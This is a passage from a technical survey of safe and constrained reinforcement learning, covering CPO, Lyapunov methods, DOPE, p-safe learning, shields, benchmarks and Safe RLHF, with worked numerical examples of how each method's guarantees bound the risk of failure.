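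The error can be large outside that neighbourhood. Suppose a robot turns right at a junction once in 100 runs and then always drives safely. After an update, it turns right once in ten runs and drives so recklessly in the right-hand corridor that it falls half the time. Turning right was safe under the old policy, so the prediction adds no risk for doing it more often. The prediction includes the risk from reckless driving, but weights it by the old frequency of one run in 100. The predicted risk is therefore 0.005, while the true risk is 0.05.

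CPO's main theorem limits this error. If an update solves the problem above exactly, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The theorem therefore permits a violation and bounds its size. With the values in the experiments, $\gamma=0.995$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the permitted excess is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted sum can never exceed 200, so for a bound of $d=10$ the theorem is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.034. If $\epsilon$ were 0.1, keeping the excess below 1 would require a trust region about 300,000 times smaller.

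Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with the full theoretical guarantee would take steps too small to be practical. The algorithm that they tested departs from the theorem in further ways:

- It replaces the reward and cost by straight-line approximations and the divergence by a quadratic one, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the constraints.
- If no policy in the trust region meets the bound, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost.
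- In most tasks it adds a safety margin to the cost, a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps.

The experiments used a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, with five or ten random seeds per task. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it near the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot it. This is evidence about training, but the costs compared included the safety margin wherever there was one. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO nearly met the bound without the margin and did better with it.

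How tightly the bound limits failures depends on the task. In one task, a point mass had 15 steps to collect apples and avoid bombs, with a cost of 1 per bomb and a limit of 0.1. A policy that meets this limit hits a bomb in at most 10.7% of runs, after correcting for the discount. In the humanoid task, the limit was 10 and a run lasted 1,000 steps, so the robot could leave the safe region in every run and still meet the limit. The discount also reduces the weight of a violation near the end of such a run to less than 1% of its full value.

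Later work keeps the theorem's structure. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a constraint based on Cantelli's inequality, which uses the mean and variance to bound the probability of a large deviation. The paper's bound on constraint violation also loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and does not account for errors in the estimated costs.

### The Lyapunov approach

Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already meets the bound. They look for a Lyapunov function $L$, a non-negative function of the working states with $L(x_0)\le d$ at the starting state, such that the baseline satisfies

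$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\Big[c(x,a)+\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,L(y)\Big]\le L(x)\quad\text{in every working state }x.$$

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequalities also has an expected cost of at most $L(x_0)$, by the argument used for barrier certificates. The agent can therefore improve its reward one state at a time, by ordinary dynamic programming, as long as its policy satisfies the inequality in each state.

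The choice of $L$ determines which policies the agent may use. In the two-action example, $L$ is a single number. If we take "always slow" as the baseline and set $L$ to its own risk, 0.01, the inequality allows only "always slow". If we set $L=0.05$, it allows "fast" with probability up to $4/29$, which is the probability the optimal policy uses. We get this larger value by adding 0.004 to the baseline's risk at each step, which spreads the unused risk of 0.04 evenly over its ten steps.

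With many states, there are many ways to spread the unused cost, and a poor choice can exclude the best policies. Chow and colleagues prove that a particular choice keeps an optimal policy available if the baseline is already close to one. This condition is strict for the delivery robot with a time-out of 30 steps, where the baseline's probability of "fast" must be within about 0.0005 of the optimal policy's, but "always slow" differs from the best stationary policy by 0.14. The example still reaches the optimum, so the theorem covers only a worst case.

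Safety requires much less than optimality here. Every policy that satisfies the inequalities meets the bound, including during training, provided that the inequalities use the correct costs and transition probabilities. When the model is unknown, Chow and colleagues replace these quantities with learned estimates, and errors in the estimates can break the guarantee. The agent also needs a baseline policy. Chow and colleagues suggest the one with the lowest expected cost, but in an unknown environment the agent would have to learn that policy too.

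In their tests on a two-dimensional planning problem, the method balanced reward and constraint better than common alternatives. When Stooke and colleagues reviewed this line of work in 2020, they found that its gains over Lagrangian methods were mixed and that it took considerable extra effort to implement.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Stronger guarantees exist when there are few enough states for the agent to keep a separate count for each action in each state. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) considers runs of $H$ steps (here $H$ is a number, not the set of working states) with unknown costs and transition probabilities. Before each run, the algorithm estimates both from the counts and calculates how wrong each estimate could plausibly be. These margins of error shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent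 has tried the action in that state.

The algorithm then treats uncertainty in opposite ways. For the constraint, it uses a pessimistic cost,

$$\text{estimated cost}+\text{cost margin}+H\times\text{transition margin}.$$

The factor $H$ appears because an error in a transition probability may send the process to a state from which every remaining step is costly. For the objective, the algorithm adds a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried and assumes the most favourable transition probabilities the data allow. Pessimism alone would keep the agent away from unfamiliar actions, so it would never learn whether they are safe.

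Bura and colleagues prove that replacing the favourable transition probabilities with the true ones can raise the expected cost by no more than the transition margins already included in the pessimistic cost. Using the favourable probabilities in the constraint therefore does not undermine it.

At first the margins are so wide that no policy may pass the pessimistic test. The agent therefore needs a baseline policy known to be safe, with a known expected cost $d_b$ strictly below the limit $d$. The difference $d-d_b$, the slack, pays for exploration. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the agent follows the baseline for a number of runs of order

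$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{(d-d_b)^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. After that, with $K$ runs in total, the regret compared with the best safe policy is at most of order

$$\frac{S H^3\sqrt{AK}}{d-d_b}.$$

Quadrupling the number of runs at most doubles the bound on regret, so the average loss per run tends to zero. Halving the slack doubles the bound on regret and makes the initial phase four times as long. The probability that every policy used during training meets the limit is at least $1-5\delta$ for a chosen $\delta$, or at least 95% when $\delta=0.01$.

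These formulas describe worst-case growth and don't predict practical training times. For the delivery robot with three states, two actions, 30 steps and a slack of 0.04, the first formula gives about nine billion runs of "always slow", which would include some 90 million falls.

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on two small problems, one with three states and one with 21. The larger problem modelled a wireless station that should avoid interruptions to a video stream while using its fast service at most five times in ten steps on average. Over 20 repetitions, DOPE never exceeded the expected-cost limit. An earlier algorithm that was optimistic only about reward was also safe, but it followed the baseline for so long that its regret was much higher. An algorithm without pessimism learned fastest on the streaming task but exceeded the limit substantially.

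### What "zero violation" means

For that last kind of algorithm, theorems typically bound the total violation over $K$ runs by a term of order $\sqrt K$. The average violation per run then goes to zero as $K$ grows, although the total may keep growing. Some definitions also let cautious runs cancel risky ones. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, where the agent must learn the limits too, the violation is a net sum. If the delivery robot alternated between policies with risks of 0.01 and 0.09, its net violation of a 0.05 limit would be zero, even though every second policy broke the limit.

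*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends zero violation to agents with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. It counts only the excesses, as Bura and colleagues do. Given weights for the objectives, its algorithm approaches a safe policy that no other safe policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. After $T$ rounds of training, the remaining gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$. A second version explores before it is given the weights and needs no further runs afterwards.

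Zero violation here means that the expected cost of every policy used in training stays within the bound, so individual runs can still enter an unsafe state. If the cost is 1 for the first entry into the forbidden set and the bound is 0.05, a training period of 100,000 runs can have zero violation and contain 5,000 failures. Li and colleagues also cover what they call stepwise safety, which also bounds an expected cost, but at a single time step.

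Their algorithm relies on a lottery to stay within the bound. Before each run, it calculates a pessimistic upper bound $u$ on the expected cost of the newly learned policy. It then draws between that policy and the known safe one, and follows the result for the whole run. If $u$ exceeds the limit $d$, the probability of drawing the safe policy is

$$\frac{u-d}{u-d_b}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot's safe policy is "always slow", with a risk of 0.01, and its new policy is "always fast". A run can fail only once, so $u$ is at most 1.

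| Upper bound on the risk of "always fast" | Probability of using "always slow" |
|---|---|
| 1 (never tried) | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 (the true risk) | 0.56 |

The last row is the lottery policy from the two-action example, in which some runs have twice the permitted risk. A new, untried policy could have any risk up to 1. In the full algorithm the new policy also improves, so the average probability of falling back on the safe one tends to zero. The final policy comes from the average of all the occupation measures used in training. That average meets the bound because the constraint is linear.

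Li and colleagues also relax the assumption of a known safe policy with known costs. If the agent knows the policy but not its costs, it first runs the policy until it has enough data to confirm that there is slack. For "always slow", with a million runs planned and 99% confidence, their formula guarantees that about 99,000 runs are enough. The robot would fall about 990 times during those runs. If the agent knows no safe policy, it has to search for one, and the guarantee weakens from zero violation to a total violation that does not grow with the length of training.

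### Benchmarks for deep methods

The counting methods do not extend to robots with cameras and dozens of joints, so researchers compare neural-network methods by experiment. The usual test is Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must stay below a speed limit or get past hazards. *SGPC* (2026) has a typical design, with eight tasks, five random seeds and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. It limits the cost per episode to 25 by default and also tests limits of 15 and 5. Four of its five main baselines are Lagrangian methods, two of them with PID control.

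*CRAX* (2026) introduces a faster benchmark with eight environments and the same limit of 25. For each method, it counts the environments in which the final policy is within the limit, and those in which it also has the highest reward of all safe methods. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the steps described above with a standard learning algorithm, was the only baseline within the limit in all eight environments on Levels 2 and 3. Similarly, Stooke and colleagues had found that simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO on an older benchmark.

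If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 on expected cost allows 25 unsafe steps in every episode. Guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 0.05 by bounding expected cost alone would require a limit of 0.05, a hundredth of the strictest limit in *SGPC*.

Methods designed for a different requirement can therefore be hard to judge on these tasks. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a limit at each step and converts the benchmark's budget $d$ to $d(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 25 would become 0.25 per step, ten times the 0.025 per step from spreading it evenly over 1,000 steps. On eight tasks, the paper's methods had much lower costs than an unconstrained algorithm and earned competitive rewards, but it acknowledges that the conversion does not generally recover the original budget.

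### Fine-tuning language models

Developers have applied the same kind of constraint to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce responses that score well on a reward model trained on people's preferences. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced, adds a separately trained cost model that scores each response for harmfulness, and uses a Lagrangian method to maximise helpfulness while keeping the expected harmfulness score below a threshold. Scores can be negative, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a score of −1 and one with a score of 9 average zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the Lagrangian method meets the constraint only on average over training, and that the cost model can give a harmful score to a response that people labelled safe. *Reinforcement Learning from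 Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models and adds a guarantee that, with high probability, training will not return a model whose expected cost exceeds the threshold. This guarantee does not limit the share of harmful responses, so it is still a bound on expected cost and not a chance constraint.

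## Learning under a bound on the probability of failure

Since the hitting risk is an expected sum of costs, methods for learning under a bound on expected cost should also apply to it. In 2024, Mazumdar and colleagues adapted one of these methods into an algorithm meant to keep the hitting risk at or below $p$ in every training run. Like DOPE, it uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of risk. DOPE requires a baseline policy with a known risk, whereas this algorithm constructs its baseline from actions known to be safe.

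### The p-safe learning algorithm

The agent knows the rewards, the starting state, and which states are forbidden or targets, but not the transition probabilities. Before each run, it estimates them from its counts $N$ of past actions and transitions:

$$\hat P(x,a,y)=\frac{N(x,a,y)}{N(x,a)}.$$

It then calculates how wrong each estimate could plausibly be. For $K$ planned runs, $|X|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a confidence parameter $w$, the width is

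$$\epsilon(x,a,y)=\sqrt{\frac{4\hat P(1-\hat P)\,\ell}{N(x,a)}}+\frac{14\,\ell}{3\,(N(x,a)-1)},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{2|X||A|K}{w}.$$

With five states, two actions, 100,000 planned runs and $w=0.01$, an estimate of 0.8 has a width of 0.20 after 1,000 trials, 0.044 after 10,000 and 0.012 after 100,000. The total uncertainty about an action, $\hat\epsilon(x,a)$, is the sum of the widths over all next states.

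The agent plans with the linear program for the best p-safe policy, but with three changes. It adds a bonus of $\hat\epsilon(x,a)$ to each reward, which encourages it to try unfamiliar actions. It may assume any transition probabilities $\tilde P$ within the widths, and picks the most favourable. And it tightens the safety constraint to

$$\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)\,\big(\hat\kappa(x,a)+3\,\hat\epsilon(x,a)\big)\le p,$$

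where $\hat\kappa$ is the estimated probability of entering the forbidden set on the next step.

One of the three $\hat\epsilon$ covers the error in $\hat\kappa$. The other two cover the difference between $\tilde P$ and the true probabilities, which may lie on opposite sides of the estimate, each up to one width away. Unlike in DOPE, the length of the run doesn't multiply this margin, because a run can fail only once. A factor of 2 would be enough, because both sets of transition probabilities sum to 1. An excess for one next state therefore means a deficit for another, and the effect on the risk is at most half the total difference.

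Since $\gamma$ and $\tilde P$ are both unknown, their product makes the balance equations nonlinear. The algorithm therefore uses the product itself as the unknown:

$$\beta(x,a,y)=\gamma(x,a)\,\tilde P(x,a,y).$$

The variable $\beta(x,a,y)$ is the expected number of times the process moves from $x$ to $y$ after action $a$. The widths give linear constraints that require each $\beta(x,a,y)$ to lie between $(\hat P-\epsilon)$ times and $(\hat P+\epsilon)$ times the sum of $\beta(x,a,z)$ over all $z$. With 1,000 working states and 10 actions, the extended program has about 10 million unknowns if any state may follow any other, compared with 10,000 in the original. The agent has to solve the extended program before every run.

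Early in training, the widths are so large that no policy satisfies the tightened constraint. Until one does, the agent follows the baseline.

The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-2w$, every policy the extended program produces during training has a hitting risk of at most $p$. The guarantee covers all of training because the confidence widths hold for all $K$ runs at once with that probability. With $w=0.01$, there is at most a 2% chance that errors in the estimates lead the agent to use a policy whose risk exceeds $p$. Even when the guarantee holds, each run can still fail with probability up to $p$.

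### What the agent must know in advance

The baseline assumes that the agent knows two things. The first is an upper bound $T$ on the number of steps in any run. The second is a safe action, one that cannot lead directly into the forbidden set, for each state from which the process could enter that set in one step. Mazumdar and colleagues call these states the proxy set. If the agent doesn't know which states are in the proxy set, it needs to know a safe action for every working state.

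In the proxy set, the baseline takes the safe action with probability at least

$$1-\frac{p}{T},$$

and elsewhere it may act at random. A run can then fail only when the agent departs from the safe action, which has probability at most $p/T$ at each step. Over at most $T$ steps, the risk is at most $p$. For $p=0.01$ and $T=100$, the agent must take the safe action with probability 0.9999, so it tries something else near danger at most once in 100 runs on average.

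The proof that states outside the proxy set are safe too cites a lemma that is wrong as printed. According to the lemma, every state outside the proxy set has a risk no higher than that of every state inside it. In the five-state problem from "Risk judged at the start and risk judged along the way", the optimal policy has a risk of 0.5 from state 1, outside the proxy set, and 0.16 from state 2, inside it. The theorem needs only the weaker fact that the risk outside is no higher than the *largest* risk inside, which is true because every failing run passes through the proxy set.

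The second assumption limits the algorithm to problems where a policy with zero risk exists, because an agent that always took the safe action in the proxy set would never fail. The delivery robot has no such policy, since even "slow" leads to a fall with probability 0.001.

The argument does extend to actions with a small known risk. If the safest action fails with probability at most $m<p/T$ at each step, the agent may depart from it with probability up to

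$$\frac{p/T-m}{1-m}.$$

For the delivery robot with a time-out of 30 steps and $p=0.05$, that is about one step in 1,500.

### The five-state experiment

Mazumdar and colleagues tested the algorithm only on the five-state problem, with $p=0.5$ and $w=0.01$. They set $T=5$, although no run there lasts more than three steps. The baseline takes action 2 with probability 0.9 in states 2 and 3 and chooses at random in state 1. (The paper prints both probabilities as belonging to action 1.)

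The gap in reward per run between the agent and the optimal policy shrank during training, and the hitting risk stayed below 0.5. The total gap was smaller when the agent knew the proxy set than when it followed the cautious baseline in every working state.

The baseline is far safer than it has to be. Its risk from state 1 is 0.087, and it earns 2.32, compared with 3.97 for the optimal policy. The agent may also have to use the baseline for a long time. With 100,000 planned runs, a rough calculation from the formulas above suggests that the extended program first has a solution after about 17,000 runs, about 1,500 of which would fail. With a factor of 2 in the constraint instead of 3, this would take about 10,500 runs.

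The paper leaves a bound on regret to future work. It argues that the policy converges to the optimal one because the widths shrink to zero, but each width shrinks only if the agent keeps trying the corresponding action.

### Why the agent needs a bound on duration

Certain termination is enough to make the hitting risk computable when the model is known, but not when it is unknown, because the agent can't tell from a limited number of steps whether a rare late event is more likely to be a success or a failure.

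Suppose a robot sometimes parks in a side corridor and waits for someone to collect it. At each step, someone collects it with probability $c$, which counts as success, or it rolls down the stairs with probability $f$. The hitting risk from the parked state is $f/(c+f)$. The robot has observed 10,000 parked steps in which neither happened, and two models might explain this.

| | Chance of collection per step | Chance of a fall per step | Chance of 10,000 uneventful steps | Hitting risk |
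|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second model | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Every run ends with probability one in both models, and the data fit both equally well, but the risk of failure is 0.01 in one and 0.99 in the other. More data doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of observations we can make both probabilities small enough that the data still fit both models equally well and the risks still differ this much.

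Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin studied objectives written in linear temporal logic. They proved that a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after finitely many steps only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run meets the objective. "Reach the target before the forbidden set" satisfies this condition only if the duration is bounded.

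A bound on the mean duration is enough to exclude both models in the table. If the robot stays parked for at most 100 steps on average, then $c+f\ge0.01$, and the chance of 10,000 uneventful steps is less than $10^{-43}$.

A bound $T$ on the duration also lets us estimate how much data the agent needs. The risk of a run stays below $p$ if every action the agent uses has a one-step risk of at most $p/T$. Establishing this for one action with 95% confidence takes about $3T/p$ trials without a failure, or 30,000 trials for $T=100$ and $p=0.01$.

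The risk of a single fixed policy is easier to estimate, because each complete run either succeeds or fails, however long it takes. If all of 59 runs succeed, the risk is below 5% with 95% confidence. Without a bound on duration, however, the agent can't predict how many steps those runs will take.

### Learning which transitions are possible

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) also excludes very rare events, by assuming that every transition is either impossible or has at least a known probability $\mu$. If $\mu$ were 0.001 for the parked robot, then after 10,000 uneventful steps we could be almost certain that the robot can neither be collected nor fall.

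Their constraint resembles McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraint. Some transitions cause one unit of damage, and the total damage in a run must never exceed a budget $\Delta$, with probability one. They compute the smallest budget $k^*(x,a)$ with which an agent can safely take action $a$ in state $x$:

$$k^*(x,a)=\max_{y\text{ possible}}\Big[\mathbf{1}[\text{damage possible on the way to }y]+\min_b k^*(y,b)\Big].$$

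Starting from zero everywhere and applying this equation repeatedly gives the right values. An agent that remembers its remaining budget satisfies the constraint if and only if it uses only actions whose $k^*$ is within that budget.

The equation depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The agent therefore has to detect transitions rather than estimate their probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it detects all of them if it tries each action in each state at least

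$$\frac1\mu\ln\frac{2|X|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

times. For the delivery robot with $\mu=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is 8,189 trials per action, including about 400 falls for "fast" alone. Castellano and colleagues assume a sampler that lets the agent try any action in any state, so the guarantee covers the policy it learns and not the learning. They also assume that every run ends under every policy.

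In their test problem, the agent can go left, which earns 1 and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. With $\Delta=5$, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under a bound of 5 on *expected* damage, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. It earns the same on average, but its damage exceeds 5 in a third of runs. Tracking the remaining budget removes this variation in damage without lowering the average reward.

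As with anytime constraints, the requirement can't express a 5% risk.

### Shields

A shield lets an ordinary learning algorithm choose actions, but blocks those that are too dangerous. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, first compute the value of each action, which is the lowest risk achievable after taking it. The shield allows an action if

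$$\delta\times\text{value of the action}\le\text{value of the safest action},$$

for a chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta=1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta=0$ the shield blocks nothing.

The test is relative, and it assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. In the two-action example, the value of "slow" is 0.01 and that of "fast" is 0.055, so the shield allows "fast" when $\delta$ is at most about 0.18 and only "slow" when $\delta$ is larger. If it allows "fast", it does so at every step, and the hitting risk can reach 0.10. No value of $\delta$ corresponds to a limit of 0.05. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability. They considered limiting the risk under the worst possible later choices, but such a shield may leave the agent with no allowed action.

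They tested the shield on the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts. The shield needs a model of the ghosts, which they learned by observing ghosts in small mazes. It doesn't need to track the dots, because they don't affect safety. Leaving out the dots reduces one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$, and looking only ten steps ahead reduces the computation further. The table shows averages over 300 training runs.

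| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 | 584 s |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 | 1,072 s |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 | 3,681 s |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 | 19,941 s |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to stop them from surrounding the player. The shield still improves the score, because the player survives longer and collects more dots. In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 0.16 to 0.71.

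*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the relative test with an absolute limit $p$ on the probability of failure. Its shield adds the remaining permitted risk to the state, as in the method described earlier, and allows only choices that stay within that risk.

The shield needs the lowest achievable risk from each state. Ordinary value iteration approaches this minimum from below, which would be unsafe here because the shield could set a risk bound that no policy can meet. After two rounds, for example, it gives only 0.0019 for the delivery robot's working state. The paper therefore uses interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

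This guarantee is stronger than that of the p-safe algorithm. Every policy the agent uses has a risk of at most $p$ from the first training run, and misleading data cannot invalidate the guarantee. If some policy has a risk strictly below $p$, the best shielded policy also approaches the true optimum as the upper bound improves. But the designer must know the transition probabilities of the part of the model that matters for safety. The rewards and the rest of the model can be unknown.

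The tests covered six simulated environments with between 81 and about 100,000 states, risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05, and between 25,000 and 500,000 training steps. The shielded agent kept to its limit throughout and earned close to the maximum reward of 1 in the four grid worlds. It clearly outperformed CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which learned to meet the constraint but earned little reward. However, the comparison favours the shielded agent, because its shield started with information that the other two methods had to learn from experience. In the two environments where the direct route was too dangerous, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an agent that ignored safety.

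### Learning where it is safe

*Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) adapts Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method to find the states from which an agent can stay safe. For a tolerance $\alpha$, a policy's safe set contains the states from which its risk is at most $\alpha$.

The agent starts from a baseline policy and repeatedly switches to the safest policy that satisfies the Lyapunov inequalities. Each new policy keeps the risk within $\alpha$ from every state in the previous safe set, so the safe set never shrinks. The proof assumes that every run ends and that the agent knows the risk and mean duration of its current policy exactly, but in practice it has to estimate both.

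A cautious agent rarely reaches the edge of its safe set, so it learns little about the states beyond. The paper therefore adds an exploratory policy, which takes as much risk as the inequalities allow. Suppose the agent is in a corridor, with a known safe route to its left and unvisited states to its right. If it goes right with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise takes the safe route, its risk is at most $\alpha$ even if every unknown state is fatal. If it comes back unharmed often enough, it can add those states to its safe set.

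Both tests used $\alpha=0.2$. On a simple problem whose state is a position and a speed, the exploring agent identified 44% of the true safe set on average after 100 million steps, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. On a simulated robot arm with neural networks, it wrongly classified 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the same learning method without exploration or Lyapunov constraints. The results varied widely between repetitions.

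These errors may arise partly because the implementation discounts future failures, which understates the risk, and because the neural-network version uses the lower of two risk estimates to avoid overestimating the danger. An agent that must not mistake an unsafe state for a safe one would do better to use the higher estimate.

### Following the gradient of the risk

A neural-network policy can also learn directly from whether runs fail. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the gradient of the hitting risk is

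$$\nabla_\theta S=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\mathbf{1}[\tau_U<\tau_E]\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(A_t\mid X_t)\Big].$$

The transition probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out, and the agent can estimate the gradient from its runs alone. Moving the parameters against the gradient makes the actions in failed runs less likely.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain use this kind of gradient for a joint chance constraint over a fixed horizon. They combine it with a Lagrange multiplier and reduce its noise with a learned estimate of the probability of staying safe. They guarantee that the policies meet the bound on average over training, so individual policies may exceed it.

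The noise is a serious problem when failures are rare, because successful runs contribute nothing to the estimate. For the delivery robot that chooses "fast" with probability $4/29$, the derivative of the risk with respect to that probability is 0.187, while the estimate from one run has a standard deviation of 1.69. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 8,000 runs per update, including 400 falls.

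Neural-network policies for continuous actions usually draw from a bell-shaped distribution around one preferred action, which can't represent a choice between two very different actions. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove that some optimal policy chooses between two actions in each state by tossing a biased coin. To train such a policy, they replace the joint chance constraint with a stricter bound on expected cost and adapt existing methods such as CPO, so the guarantee is only as good as the one for the underlying method. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, this improved the reward under the same safety limits.

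### Safety at all times

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that aims for no violations at all instead of a risk of at most $p$. The agent faces an adversary who sees each action and then chooses a disturbance $d$. A safety margin $g(x)$ is negative in the forbidden states and non-negative elsewhere. The agent should collect as much reward as possible while staying in states from which it can avoid failure forever, whatever the adversary does.

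The method learns two functions. The safety value $Q^\phi$ estimates the lowest margin that the current policy will reach. The joint value $Q$ estimates future reward, but caps it at the safety value:

$$Q(x,a,d)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,g\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\min_{d'}Q(x',a',d')\big],\ Q^\phi(x,a,d)\Big\}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $x'$ is the next state. An action that leads to failure has a negative safety value, so no reward can make it attractive. The agent updates the safety value faster than the joint value so the cap tracks changes in the policy.

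For finitely many states, Rao and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy that is always safe, provided that learning reaches the neighbourhood of a safe solution. The policy stays safe from then on. The theorem also requires the margin to be multiplied by a factor large enough that the cap never reduces the rewards of safe actions. With rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and a smallest safety value of 0.1, this factor must be at least 1,010. Rao and colleagues note that such large values can make learning unstable.

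The theorem also assumes that every action that might leave the safe region has a clearly negative safety value. This can fail when transitions are random, because the safety value averages over next states. Suppose an action leads to permanent failure, with a margin of −1, one time in ten, and otherwise to a permanently safe state with a margin of 1. Its average is 0.8, so it counts as safe despite the risk, and the theorem doesn't apply. The assumption also doesn't suit the delivery robot, which can't avoid all risk of falling.

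Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version of the method on simulated robots in 11 environments with adversarial disturbances. In each environment, they ran five trained policies 300 times each. The method's highest mean cost in any environment was 0.03 per run, and in seven environments the mean cost was zero to two decimal places. The three constrained-MDP methods were less consistent, and PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 153 in one environment. The new method also earned the highest reward in six of the 11 environments.

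Even if there were no failures in 1,500 runs, that would show only, with 95% confidence, that the five policies fail on average in less than about 0.2% of runs. The theorem can't make up for this limitation because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't cover neural networks.
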